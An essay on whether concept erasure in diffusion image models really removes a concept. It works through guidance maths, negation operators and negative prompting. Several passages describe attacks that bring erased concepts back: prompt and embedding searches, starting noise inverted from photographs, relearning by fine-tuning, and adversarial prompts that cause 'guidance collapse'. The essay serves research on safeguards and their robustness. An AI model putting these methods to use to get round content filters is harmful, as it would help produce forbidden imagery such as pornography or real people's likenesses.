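# Is Steering a Generator Away From a Concept the Same as Removing It?

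## What is the difference between avoiding a concept and not having it?

A text-to-image model generates pictures from written prompts. Such models learn from enormous collections of captioned images, and they pick up things their makers would rather leave out, such as pornography, the likenesses of real people and the styles of living artists. Concept erasure means editing a trained model so that it stops generating a named concept, regardless of what the edit changes inside the model. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned from particular training examples.

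The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on cleaned data. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 test prompts through the retrained model and still counted 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for the older version. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion, edits the existing weights in 1,000 short training steps and needs only the name of the concept. They wrote that it removes concepts permanently, and that even a user who has the weights cannot get around it. Two years later, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, brought erased concepts back with a small amount of further training. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "erased" means.

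### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. The coarse layout comes first and the fine detail later. To train one, engineers take a real image, mix it with a known quantity of noise, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the mixture. If x is the noisy image, then

x = α · image + σ · noise,

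where α and σ set the proportions. The network's estimate is the noise prediction. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which changes nothing in the argument.

The network can make its prediction with a prompt c, written ε(x, c), or without one, written ε(x). In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained a single network to do both by randomly blanking out the prompt during training. ε(x) estimates what to take away from x to leave a plausible picture of anything, while ε(x, "church") estimates what to take away to leave a plausible picture of a church.

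The noise prediction is approximately the score multiplied by a negative factor, ε(x) ≈ −σ · score. The score is the gradient of the log probability of an image, which is the direction in which to change every pixel so that the image becomes more probable. The factor is negative because noise makes an image less probable, so subtracting the noise makes it more probable.

Sampling from ε(x, c) alone tends to give pictures only loosely related to the prompt. Guidance fixes this by exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes:

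guided prediction = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

At s = 1 this is just the conditional prediction. Gandikota and colleagues used s = 7.5 for some of their test images.

Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and that at some step α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and the noisy pixel is 0.5. The network predicts noise of 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt "church". Solving the mixing equation for the image gives (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.475 without the prompt and 0.40 with it, so the prompt makes this pixel slightly darker. With s = 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, which makes the pixel much darker, about −0.09. The sampler takes a step towards that estimate and repeats the calculation at a lower noise level. Negative guidance reverses the sign in front of the bracket, which makes the pixel lighter and moves it away from "church".

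By Bayes' rule, log p(x|c) − log p(x) equals log p(c|x) minus a term that does not depend on the image x. The bracket, which is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, is therefore the gradient of log p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that x shows concept c. So a network that can draw churches on request implicitly contains a church recogniser. Ho and Salimans caution that this is exact only for perfect scores, because a trained network's output need not be the gradient of any function.

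This is awkward for erasure, because pushing a sample away from churches with this bracket requires a network whose church prediction still works. Without stored knowledge of churches, the bracket gives no direction to push in.

### What "erased" can mean

The statement that "church" is erased from a model can make three claims of very different strength:

1. Erased by name: the model does not produce a church when a user asks for one.
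2. Erased for every input: nothing that a user can feed into the model makes it produce a church.
3. Erased from the weights: the weights hold nothing that would make churches easier to produce or relearn than they would be for a model that never learned them.

Liu and Zhang state the weakest claim formally. An erasure method targets a list of prompts and aims to reduce the probability of a church image to zero for each one. The condition does not cover prompts off the list or what happens if someone changes the weights slightly.

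Even erasing a concept by name can fail. "Church" was the hardest to erase of the ten object classes on which Gandikota and colleagues tried their method. An image classifier found a church in 73.8% of the original model's pictures and 54.2% of the edited model's, while the average over the ten classes fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. In some pictures, the edit removed the crosses but left the building. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, got better results with the same method, averaging about 1% on a set of ten objects that also includes churches. So suppose the edit has worked and the prompt "an image of a church" now produces a house, a meadow or a street.

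A model that no longer produces a church when asked for one by name can still produce one from other inputs. A user can describe the church without naming it, for example by asking for a wedding party outside an old stone building with a steeple and stained glass. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) therefore scores direct prompts separately from prompts that only hint at the concept. Text is also only one kind of input. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists attacks that search for prompts, learned embeddings (strings of numbers fed in where the words would go), images used as prompts, and the starting noise itself. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise by running the diffusion process backwards from photographs of churches. Edited models rebuilt the photographs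 from this noise, which was not markedly less probable than the noise behind ordinary pictures.

Taken literally, "every input" may be a standard no model can meet, because starting noise can take any value. Rusanovsky and colleagues ask only that an edited model no longer produce any church "with a reasonable likelihood". A recovered church also counts against the erasure only to the extent that the model, rather than the input, supplied it. A model given a photograph of a church with the middle cut out may be able to fill the gap reasonably well without knowing anything about churches, and starting noise computed from a photograph may carry some of the photograph with it.

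Suppose we add a small module to the original, unedited model that detects anything church-like in the half-finished picture and steers the picture away from it at every step. If the module works perfectly, no input yields a church. But every weight that draws churches is still in place, and the model now has a church detector as well. If the module is removed or further training weakens it, the churches return.

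Real cases come close to this. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a language model whose score on the material to be forgotten fell from 78.9 to 0. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the context and rounding the weights to four bits all failed to restore it, but further training succeeded. These failed attacks do not establish that every input would fail. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues studied tiny two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. The networks were trained to recognise logical clauses, such as "these four variables are all true". The researchers ran training in reverse on one clause until the network stopped detecting it, but the weights that encoded the clause hardly changed direction. In the neurons that detect clauses, the cosine distance from the original weights (0 for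 identical, 1 for unrelated) was 0.000 to three decimals. When retrained on examples of the clause, the network recovered 80% detection after a median of seven passes of training.

Quick relearning alone is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because a capable network may learn any new concept quickly. This is why the claim about the weights mentions a model that never learned churches. *Source-Free Class Relearning (2026)* includes such a control: image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class, which scored 0% on that class. An existing relearning attack raised their score to around 66% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, even though their weights held no knowledge of the class to recover. Without this control, the same result on an edited classifier would have looked like proof that the erasure had failed.

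The absence of a concept from a model's weights does not guarantee its absence from the outputs either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number. Even if developers delete every trace of it from the training data and retrain the model, the model may still generate it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Likewise, a model that never saw a church but did see castles, towers and crosses might assemble one from a detailed description. Full removal therefore requires both of the stronger claims to hold, since neither implies the other.

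Bogen and colleagues make a related distinction between the targeted removal of information from a model and the targeted suppression of content in its outputs. They use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking specific examples out of the training data and training again, which researchers often call the gold standard of unlearning. They doubt that this standard is well defined for a concept, because somebody has to decide which images to exclude. For churches, that would mean deciding about town skylines, wedding albums and Christmas cards. Excluding too few would leave the concept in the model, while excluding too many would also remove much of European architecture. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's holiday photos from Disney World. The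 claim about the weights relies on a comparison with a model that "never learned" the concept, and what counts as such a model is partly a matter of choice. That makes the claim less precise, but I don't think it makes it meaningless, since a model trained without any picture that a classifier labels "church" is a usable comparison.

### Two hypotheses about an edited model

The usual test of an erasure is to prompt the model with the concept's name and look at the picture. If the prompt "church" produces a street without a church, the model can seem to have lost the ability to draw churches. Lu and colleagues explain that a diffusion model given a random string of letters still returns a coherent picture, never static, so a coherent picture of something else looks like a sign that the word has no meaning to the model.

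The guidance formula shows why the inference fails. For a meaningless prompt, ε(x, c) is close to ε(x), so the bracket nearly vanishes and the sampler drifts to whatever plausible picture the starting noise favours. A model without the concept of a church would respond to the word "church" in the same way. A model edited so that its church prediction points away from churches also ends at a plausible picture, because the unconditional prediction still pulls towards plausible pictures in general. Since both models produce the street, the picture shows that the concept is erased by name for that prompt and that noise, but not whether the concept is still in the weights.

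Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could explain why an edited model stops generating a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides generation, so "church" steers the sampler elsewhere, though the model's knowledge of churches may stay intact. In destruction-based removal, "church" still steers the sampler towards churches, but the edit has lowered the unconditional probability of church images, so the sampler produces a nearby image that is still probable.

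*No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves that the unconditional score is the average of the conditional scores, each weighted by how probable its prompt is given the image. In the original model, the scores for church prompts therefore contribute to the unconditional prediction whenever a partly generated image begins to look like a church. An edit that changes only the response to the word "church" can leave that contribution intact, but destroying the concept would require changing it too.

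If a model is only avoiding the concept "church", the images it makes in place of churches should vary widely, much like pictures made without a prompt. Churches should also reappear when something other than the word leads towards them, such as a half-finished image of a church from the original model. If the concept has been destroyed, the replacements should be consistent, perhaps one castle after another, and the model should turn the half-finished church into something else. Lu and colleagues conclude from tests of this kind that most current methods lean towards avoidance, though some looked like destruction under one test and avoidance under another.

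"Destruction" is defined only by a lower probability of generating the concept, here images of churches, so the weights may still hold most of what they held before. Gradient ascent, which is training in reverse, is one of the methods that Lu and colleagues place nearest to destruction, yet it left the clause almost untouched in the small networks of Kodama and colleagues. Those networks have two layers and are very different from Stable Diffusion, so this result does not refute the classification. However, it shows that a method can behave like destruction in every test of its outputs and still leave open whether the concept is gone from the weights.

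## What does "not" mean when probability distributions are combined?

Negative guidance subtracts the gradient of log p(c|x) from the score. Subtracting a logarithm means dividing by its argument, so at strength η the target is p(x)/p(c|x)^η. Erased Stable Diffusion trains towards the same target. A person who asks for "no churches" probably wants the pictures the model would have made anyway, without the ones that contain churches. These two targets can differ a great deal, and in some cases the negative guidance target is not a probability distribution.

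### "And", "or" and "not" as arithmetic

The idea of negating a concept by division comes from work on energy-based models. Such a model gives every image x an energy E(x), a single number that is low where the image is probable:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z.

Z is the normalising constant, the total of e^(−E) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible images to compute Z, but a sampler doesn't need it because it uses only the gradient of E. The sampler starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges the image towards lower energy, adding a little fresh noise each time.

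Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained a separate energy model for each concept and then combined the models without further training. If E₁ and E₂ are the energies for concepts c₁ and c₂, their rules are:

- c₁ and c₂: p(x|c₁) · p(x|c₂), with energy E₁ + E₂
- c₁ or c₂: p(x|c₁) + p(x|c₂), with energy −log(e^(−E₁) + e^(−E₂))
- c₂ but not c₁: p(x|c₂) / p(x|c₁)^α, with energy E₂ − αE₁

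A product is large only where both factors are large, so "church and snow" keeps pictures that are plausible both as churches and as snow scenes. A sum is large where either term is. Dividing by p(x|c₁) favours images improbable as pictures of c₁, and α sets how strongly.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, extended "and" and "not" to diffusion models. A noise prediction plays the same role in sampling as the gradient of an energy, so they add noise predictions instead of energies. For "and" they use p(x) · p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x), which assumes that the two concepts are independent given the image. This counts the image's general plausibility, p(x), only once, whereas multiplying p(x|c₁) by p(x|c₂) would count it twice.

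"Or" is harder. The energy formula above holds only if both models have the same Z. Otherwise, as *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) explains, the mixture requires the ratio of the two constants, and a diffusion model learns only the gradient of log p(x), in which Z no longer appears. This may be why Liu and colleagues define no "or". Their "not" is

p(x | c₂, not c₁) ∝ p(x) · p(c₂|x) / p(c₁|x),

where ∝ means "proportional to". In terms of noise predictions, with w as the strength, it becomes

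ε(x) + w · [ε(x, c₂) − ε(x, c₁)].

If there is no c₂, ε(x) replaces ε(x, c₂), and the result is exactly the negative guidance of the previous section.

### Why "not" comes with a second concept

Both groups tie the negated concept to another one that the image should show. One of the two reasons Du and colleagues give is mathematical. On its own, 1/p(x|church)^α is largest where churches are least probable, and nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are static that looks nothing like a church. The total over all images is then infinite, so no constant Z can turn these values into probabilities. Samplers run on such a formula produce chaotic textures that contain no church but are useless as images.

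Their other reason is that negation can be ambiguous. The opposite of "alive" may be "dead", but a stone is not alive either, and few people would call it the opposite. Liu and colleagues make the same point with "dark", whose negation could be "bright" or random noise. "A building, but not a church" has a fairly clear meaning because the word "building" supplies the alternatives. "A landscape, but not a church" would suggest different ones.

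In a diffusion model, p(x) already favours plausible pictures, so negation may not need the second concept. This matters for erasure, because the request is usually just "no churches", with no replacement specified. Whether p(x) is enough to keep samples plausible under negation depends on the strength of the division and the shapes of the two distributions, as a one-dimensional example below shows.

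### How well division works in tests

Du and colleagues tested their operators on computer-rendered scenes with one main object. They trained one energy model for the object's position and another for its colour, then used a classifier that was 99.9% accurate on colour to check the generated images.

| Request | Position correct | Named colour present |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 98.4% | 20.1% |
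| Position and colour | 80.1% | 81.25% |
| Position, but not colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |

When the request left colour open, the named colour appeared in 20.1% of images, about the rate expected by chance with five colours. Negating that colour roughly halved the rate to 9.6%, still well above zero, and made the position less accurate. Negating the position while asking for a colour worked better, reducing the unwanted position from 12.8% of images to 3.3%. The negation strength was very low (α = 0.01), which may partly explain these results.

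They also negated four colours at once, and the fifth appeared in 98.2% of images. If each negation had cut the odds of its colour by the same factor as the single negation did, the fifth would have appeared in only about 37% of images. Something else, perhaps the strength, probably differed between the two tests.

We can learn less about negation from Liu and colleagues' results. They trained a diffusion model on photographs of faces labelled for smiling, glasses and gender, one label at a time, then requested combinations such as "glasses, but not male". Classifiers judged that the images matched the request 92.7% of the time with two attributes and 68.9% with three. The energy-based method scored 93.1% and 30.0%. These scores cover both "and" and "not", so they do not show how often negation failed. Each attribute also had only two values, so "not male" meant little more than "female".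 Liu and colleagues did not attempt negation for object positions, where "not there" could mean anywhere else. Later tests still combine negation with a second concept. *CoInD* (2025) negates one attribute and fixes all the others, as in a pink digit that is neither 3 nor 4.

In *Energy Generative Modeling*, Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) tested the three operators in two dimensions, where each sample is a point on a plane. They trained energy model A on four clusters at the corners of a square, (±3, ±3), and energy model B on four clusters on the axes, 4 units from the centre. "A and B" produced a ring of samples at compromise positions between neighbouring clusters, since no point belongs to both sets. "A or B" favoured B because the two models' normalisation differed slightly, by 0.023 on a scale of about 62.

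For "B but not A", Wang and colleagues used the energy E_B − 0.35 · E_A. Out of 5,000 samples, 4,973 landed within 1.5 units of a B centre, and none landed within 1.5 units of an A centre. It is unclear how much the negation contributed to this, because they report no such count for B alone. Neighbouring A and B centres are about 3.2 units apart, so samples from B alone might hardly ever have come that close to an A centre anyway. Du and colleagues do report a baseline, the 20.1% with colour left open, so their test is more informative even though its result is less impressive.

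### Dividing by churches or discarding them

Ratio negation targets p(x)/p(c|x)^η. The complement targets p(x)(1 − p(c|x)), which weights each image by the probability that it does not show the concept. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) argues that negative guidance should aim for the complement.

Suppose a model's pictures fall into three groups. Obvious churches make up 10% of the pictures, old stone buildings make up 20%, and everything else makes up 70%. The probability that a picture shows a church is 0.95 in the first group, 0.30 in the second, and 0.01 in the third.

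For the ratio at η = 1, the three groups get weights of 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, 0.20/0.30 = 0.667 and 0.70/0.01 = 70. For the complement, they get 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 and 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693. Dividing each weight by its total gives the new shares:

| Group | Original share | Ratio (η = 1) | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious churches | 10% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| Old stone buildings | 20% | 0.94% | 16.7% |
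| Everything else | 70% | 98.9% | 82.7% |

The complement column shows the proportions that would remain after generating 1,000 pictures and deleting those that show a church. This would remove 95 pictures from the first group, 60 from the second and 7 from the third, leaving 838. By Bayes' rule, the column is the distribution of the model's images given that they do not show a church.

The ratio suppresses obvious churches more strongly, but it also removes nearly all the old stone buildings, even though 70% of those were not churches. Lowering η does not solve this, because at η = 0.1 the old stone buildings recover to 15.7% while the obvious churches rise again to 7.0%.

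The ratio also ranks harmless pictures by how little they resemble churches. Suppose half of "everything else" consists of beaches, for which the probability of a church is 0.01% instead of 1%. Beaches would then make up 99% of the distribution under the ratio, compared with about 42% under the complement. Someone who wants no churches has no reason to care whether that probability is 1% or 0.01%, but dividing by it creates a 100-fold difference in weight.

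The same difference appears in the push that each rule gives the sampler. The ratio adds −η · ∇log p(c|x) to the score, where ∇ stands for the gradient. For the complement, the chain rule gives

∇log(1 − p(c|x)) = −[p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · ∇log p(c|x).

The complement and the ratio push in the same direction, but the complement multiplies the gradient by the odds that the image shows the concept. These odds are 19 for an obvious church, 0.43 for an old stone building and 0.01 for everything else, while the ratio at η = 1 always uses a multiplier of 1. So the complement pushes hard when a church is taking shape and barely affects other pictures. Koulischer and colleagues based a sampling method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, on the complement formula.

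### When the ratio is not a distribution

The three groups hide a more serious problem, because a sum over three groups always has a finite total. Suppose instead that an "image" is a single number x. The model's outputs follow the bell curve N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs that show the concept follow N(2, 0.25), a narrower curve centred on 2. Since p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the ratio at η = 1 is

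p(x)/p(c|x) ∝ p(x)² / p(x|c).

The precision of a bell curve is 1 divided by its variance, and it measures how quickly the curve falls away from its centre. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions, and dividing subtracts them. Here p(x)² has precision 2 and p(x|c) has precision 4, so the ratio p(x)²/p(x|c) has precision 2 − 4 = −2. Because its precision is negative, the ratio grows without limit in both directions. It is proportional to e^(x² − 8x), and the area under it is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution and can't be sampled.

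This happens because the concept's curve is narrow, so p(x|c) shrinks much faster than p(x) far from 2. The ratio therefore grows even as x becomes less likely under p(x). The example is not especially contrived, since concepts are usually narrower than the set of all pictures. Pixel values have limits, which would keep the total finite for finished pictures, but the probability could still concentrate on the extreme pictures that look least like the concept.

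Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, prove that dividing one distribution by another gives an improper distribution in many cases. They illustrate the problem with two bell curves, centred on −1.25 and 1.25. Dividing the first by the second raised to the power 0.1 shifts probability away from the second curve, roughly as intended. At a power of 0.5, probability concentrates below −3. They propose instead the contrast, p₁²/(p₁ + p₂). It equals p₁ multiplied by the probability that a sample came from p₁ rather than p₂, if both were equally likely beforehand, so it resembles the complement.

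Even when a weaker division gives a proper distribution, that distribution can favor outputs the original model almost never produces. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(2, 0.25), the ratio has a finite total whenever η is below 1/3. At η = 0.2, it is a bell curve with mean −4 and variance 2.5. A user who asked to avoid outputs around 2 would get half of their samples from below −4, where the original model puts about 3 in 100,000.

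The complement, by contrast, can always be normalised. Koulischer and colleagues point out that the factor 1 − p(c|x) is never above 1, so the result never exceeds p(x) before normalisation. If 3% of outputs show the concept, the complement is N(0, 1) minus 0.03 times N(2, 0.25), divided by 0.97. This is the original bell curve with a dent on its right side. The density at 2 falls from 0.054 to 0.031, and the rest of the curve hardly changes.

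Adding noise can make the ratio a proper distribution again. Noise of variance v widens the two curves to variances 1 + v and 0.25 + v, so the precision at η = 1 becomes

2/(1 + v) − 1/(0.25 + v),

which is positive only when v is above 0.5. In the previous section's mixing equation, the variance of the noise relative to the image is σ²/α². The example step there, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, has v = 0.5625, which is only just enough. Since the noise shrinks as sampling goes on, a sampler would begin with a well-defined target and lose it on the way. Stronger guidance loses it sooner: at η = 7.5, v has to be above about 5.4.

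Even where the ratio exists, subtracting scores at every noise level does not quite sample from it. Garipov and colleagues explain that the sampler needs the score of the combined distribution after noise is added, but subtraction combines the scores of distributions that had noise added separately. At η = 0.2 and v = 1, adding noise to the ratio target gives a bell curve with mean −4 and variance 3.5, while combining the noisy parts gives a mean of about −0.7 and a variance of 2.3. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* adds correction steps at each noise level to deal with this mismatch.

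The complement avoids the mismatch, provided p(c|x) is the probability that the finished image will show the concept, given the noisy image x. The complement is p(x) minus the part of p(x) that belongs to the concept, and blurring a difference gives the same result as blurring each part and then subtracting. In a one-dimensional test with several bell curves, Koulischer and colleagues removed one curve using the exact value of p(c|x). The complement reproduced the remaining curves, while negation with a constant strength failed completely. They caution that negation may fail less drastically in the very high-dimensional space of images.

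### What each operator needs to know about the concept

The two rules have also been compared on images of coloured handwritten digits. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) derives the complement's rule for "not" as part of a larger system for logical requests, then tests it against simpler rules. With no guidance, 90.2% of images already satisfied a request such as "not a 3", because most digits are not a 3. Subtracting the guidance bracket at constant strength raised this to 99.4%, compared with 97.4% for the complement and 92.6% for an energy-style rule that subtracts a small multiple of the conditional prediction.

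So ratio negation avoided the concept more often than the supposedly exact rule. Part of this is expected from the three groups, because the ratio removes borderline images along with the unwanted ones. But an exact complement should satisfy every request, and this one failed 2.6% of them. One likely cause is that Alesiani and colleagues cap the multiplier at 3 to keep the sampler stable. The obvious churches above needed a multiplier of 19, so the cap weakens the push away from the concept in the images that most resemble it.

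On photographs of faces, the complement satisfied 80% of negated requests, compared with 75% for constant negation and 52% with no guidance. It also preserved image quality better, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. Constant negation raised this distance from 21.6 to 32.9, while the complement raised it only to 23.6. This fits the idea that constant negation drives images towards places where p(x) is low, though two attributes, hair colour and gender, are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

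The complement's disadvantage is that it needs the value of p(c|x) in addition to the guidance bracket that both rules use. This value can come from a separate classifier trained on noisy images or, as Alesiani and colleagues describe, from the diffusion model. In their method, known noise is added to the picture, the model predicts that noise under each possible label, and the label with the smallest error gets the highest probability. Mistakes in the estimate can have a large effect, since raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the multiplier from 19 to 99.

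Both rules have the problem from the previous section, that the bracket gives no direction without stored knowledge of churches. Without that knowledge, the implied p(c|x) would be the same for every image, so both operators would return p(x), including any churches it still contains.

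## What does negative guidance do while an image is being made?

Text-to-image models handle the word "without" badly. In an example from Koulischer and colleagues, asking for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache almost always produces one with a mustache. Stable Diffusion and similar tools therefore have a second text box for a negative prompt, which describes what should stay out of the picture. Negative prompting is a form of negative guidance that steers the image away from that description with the same strength at every step.

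### One step, two formulas

Suppose a user asks for "a village street" and enters "church" as the negative prompt. At each step, the network processes the same noisy picture x with different texts, and the sampler combines the resulting noise predictions. One common formula starts from the unconditional prediction, adds the bracket for the prompt and subtracts the bracket for the concept:

ε(x) + s · [ε(x, street) − ε(x)] − λ · [ε(x, church) − ε(x)].

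The other common formula takes ordinary guidance and puts the negative prompt where the blank prompt would go:

ε(x, church) + s · [ε(x, street) − ε(x, church)].

Multiplying out the brackets shows that the second formula is the first with λ = s − 1, but the second needs two predictions per step instead of three. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, measured 5.45 seconds per image for the two-prediction formula and 6.80 seconds for a three-prediction one.

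The pixel from the first section had a noisy value of 0.5, an unconditional prediction of 0.20 and a church prediction of 0.30. If the street prediction is 0.22 and s = 7.5, the guided prediction without a negative prompt is 0.35, and the clean pixel is about 0.36. With "church" in the blank slot, the guided prediction is 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.22 − 0.30) = −0.30, and the clean pixel is much lighter, at 0.85.

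### A constant push is strongest in the wrong place

The bracket for a concept is the gradient of log p(c|x), which is small wherever the model already gives the concept a probability close to 1. For example, p(c|x) barely changes between similar pictures of an obvious church. In pictures that look nothing like a church, log p(c|x) can still change quickly, so the bracket can be large even though there is no church to avoid.

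The earlier one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. The model's outputs follow N(0, 1), and the 3% that show the concept follow N(2, 0.25). Subtracting the model's score from the concept's gives a bracket of 8 − 3x. The table lists the push away from the concept at strength 1, with and without multiplying it by the odds p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x)).

| Position x | Probability of the concept | Constant push | Push times the odds |
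|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.00002 | 8 | 0.0002 |
| −2 | almost 0 | 14 | almost 0 |

At −2, the model's own score pulls the sample back towards 0 with a strength of 2, while the constant push drives it away from 0 with a strength of 14. The odds from the complement formula in the previous section remove this problem.

Real images show a milder version of the same fault. Koulischer and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for a medieval feast, with "kids playing football" as the negative prompt. The feast was unlikely to include football anyway, but constant negative prompting removed all the people from the picture.

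### Estimating the odds during sampling

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, multiplies the bracket by these odds and a fixed strength λ₀. A diffusion model does not output p(c|x), so the method estimates it from the path the sample takes.

Each sampling step adds a little fresh noise, so the new picture lands near the predicted point but not exactly on it. Let μ be the point that the unconditional prediction implies, μ_c the point that the concept prediction implies, and β the variance of the fresh noise. Bayes' rule then gives the update

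log p(c|new x) = log p(c|old x) + [‖new x − μ‖² − ‖new x − μ_c‖²] / 2β.

If the picture ends up closer to μ_c than to μ, the concept becomes more probable. For example, with β = 0.01, a single pixel might come out at 0.50 when the concept prediction (μ_c) implied 0.49 and the unconditional prediction (μ) implied 0.42. The added term is then (0.0064 − 0.0001)/0.02 = 0.315, which multiplies the probability by e^0.315 ≈ 1.37 and raises it from 1% to 1.37%.

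A whole picture has thousands of such values, and the estimate falls much faster than it rises. This is because a model of cats alone can be far more wrong about a half-finished truck than a model of all images ever is about a cat. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues shrink each change to about a fifth of its size, add a small upward bias and keep the probability between fixed limits. Their estimate stayed close to the exact value in a one-dimensional test, but with these adjustments it no longer strictly follows Bayes' rule.

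They compared the method with constant negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion on CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. Safe Latent Diffusion also varies its push, separately for each pixel. It pushes only where the prompt's prediction minus the concept's prediction is below a threshold, and its weight grows with the size of the difference, up to a cap. A pixel where the two predictions are equal gets no push.

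Each test used two networks, one trained on all ten classes and the other only on the class to avoid. The first generated images while the sampler pushed them away from the second's predictions. Dynamic Negative Guidance started with an assumed 1% probability that the image belonged to the avoided class and a λ₀ of around 5. Its initial push was therefore about 0.05, a tenth of the typical constant push, and it exceeded the constant push once the estimated probability passed about 9%.

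The researchers removed airplanes, cars, birds and cats in turn. At settings strong enough to eliminate nearly all images of the unwanted class, Dynamic Negative Guidance gave the best image quality and the most even balance among the other nine classes in all four cases. At weaker settings, Safe Latent Diffusion could give better image quality, for example when 3% of the images still showed airplanes. Koulischer and colleagues attribute this to its pixel-by-pixel weights, which let it change one part of a picture and leave the rest alone.

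Even with the odds, Dynamic Negative Guidance did not keep the other digits in balance when it removed the digit 0 from a model of handwritten digits. It produced too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s. Removing exactly the 0s would have left the proportions of the other digits almost unchanged.

There is less evidence on text prompts. Koulischer and colleagues used five prompts, such as an English breakfast with "egg, sausage" as the negative prompt, and tuned the settings for each one. When the negative prompt was irrelevant, their method changed pictures less than constant prompting did, but they did not use a detector to check that the eggs were gone. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a broader test with 200 pairs, each made up of a prompt and a concept to suppress. Some of the prompts describe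 places where the concept tends to appear without being requested, as a church might in a village.

### Why the sampler misses its target

Combining scores at each noise level causes the mismatch mentioned in the previous section. For the product of two distributions, q₁ and q₂, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* sets out the difference between the distribution whose score the sampler needs and the one whose score it gets, with "blur" standing for added noise:

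needed: blur(q₁ · q₂)

obtained: blur(q₁) · blur(q₂).

The two agree only when the noise is zero. An ordinary diffusion sampler relies on each distribution being a slightly less blurred version of the one before, but the combined distributions are not related in this way. The sampler can therefore finish in the wrong place even though its last score is right, and the same problem arises when one distribution is divided by another.

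In the one-dimensional example, ratio negation at η = 0.2 has a target with mean −4 and variance 2.5. Suppose a sampler follows the combined scores from pure noise to zero noise in very small steps, without adding fresh noise. Solving its equation of motion gives final samples with a mean of about −0.7 and a variance of 1.3. This error is helpful because it keeps the samples much closer to the model's normal outputs than the target is. At η = 1, where no valid target exists, the same sampler still returns a bell curve, now with mean −4.8. Fewer than one in a million of the original model's outputs fall below that point. This may partly explain why negative prompting gives reasonable pictures at moderate strength and strange ones at higher strength.

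*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* repairs the sampler by making it pause at each noise level. The sampler takes several small steps along the combined score, adding fresh noise each time, until the samples settle into the combined distribution for that level. It then lowers the noise. In one test, the model had to place up to five objects at given positions in computer-rendered scenes. With five objects, the ordinary sampler put all of them in the right place in 57.4% of its pictures, and the repaired sampler did so in 62.3%. With a model that outputs an energy, the sampler can also reject bad steps, and this combination reached 72.7%. In a two-dimensional test with equal computation, taking extra ordinary steps instead closed less than half of the gap in log likelihood. The better samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling.

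These measurements cover products, mixtures and guidance towards a class, but not negation. A more accurate sampler helps only if the target is sensible, and for ratio negation it could make the results worse. At η = 0.2 it would carry the samples to −4, and at η = 1 the samples would have nowhere to settle once the noise became small.

### When the prompt and the negative prompt agree

An attacker can search for an adversarial prompt, often near-gibberish, that makes a model produce a forbidden concept without naming it. Suppose the network makes the same predictions for such a prompt as for "church", so that both predictions for the example pixel are 0.30. With the negative prompt in the blank slot, the bracket is zero and the guided prediction is 0.30, so the sampler follows the church prediction.

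Jain and colleagues call this failure guidance collapse. Their first remedy, unconditional anchoring, is to start from the unconditional prediction:

ε(x) + s · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, church)].

This is the formula Liu and colleagues had used for "not", and it matches the first formula in this section when λ = s. When the bracket is zero, only the unconditional prediction of 0.20 remains, so the adversarial prompt has no effect. The resulting pictures may still contain churches, but churches should be no more common than in pictures made without a prompt.

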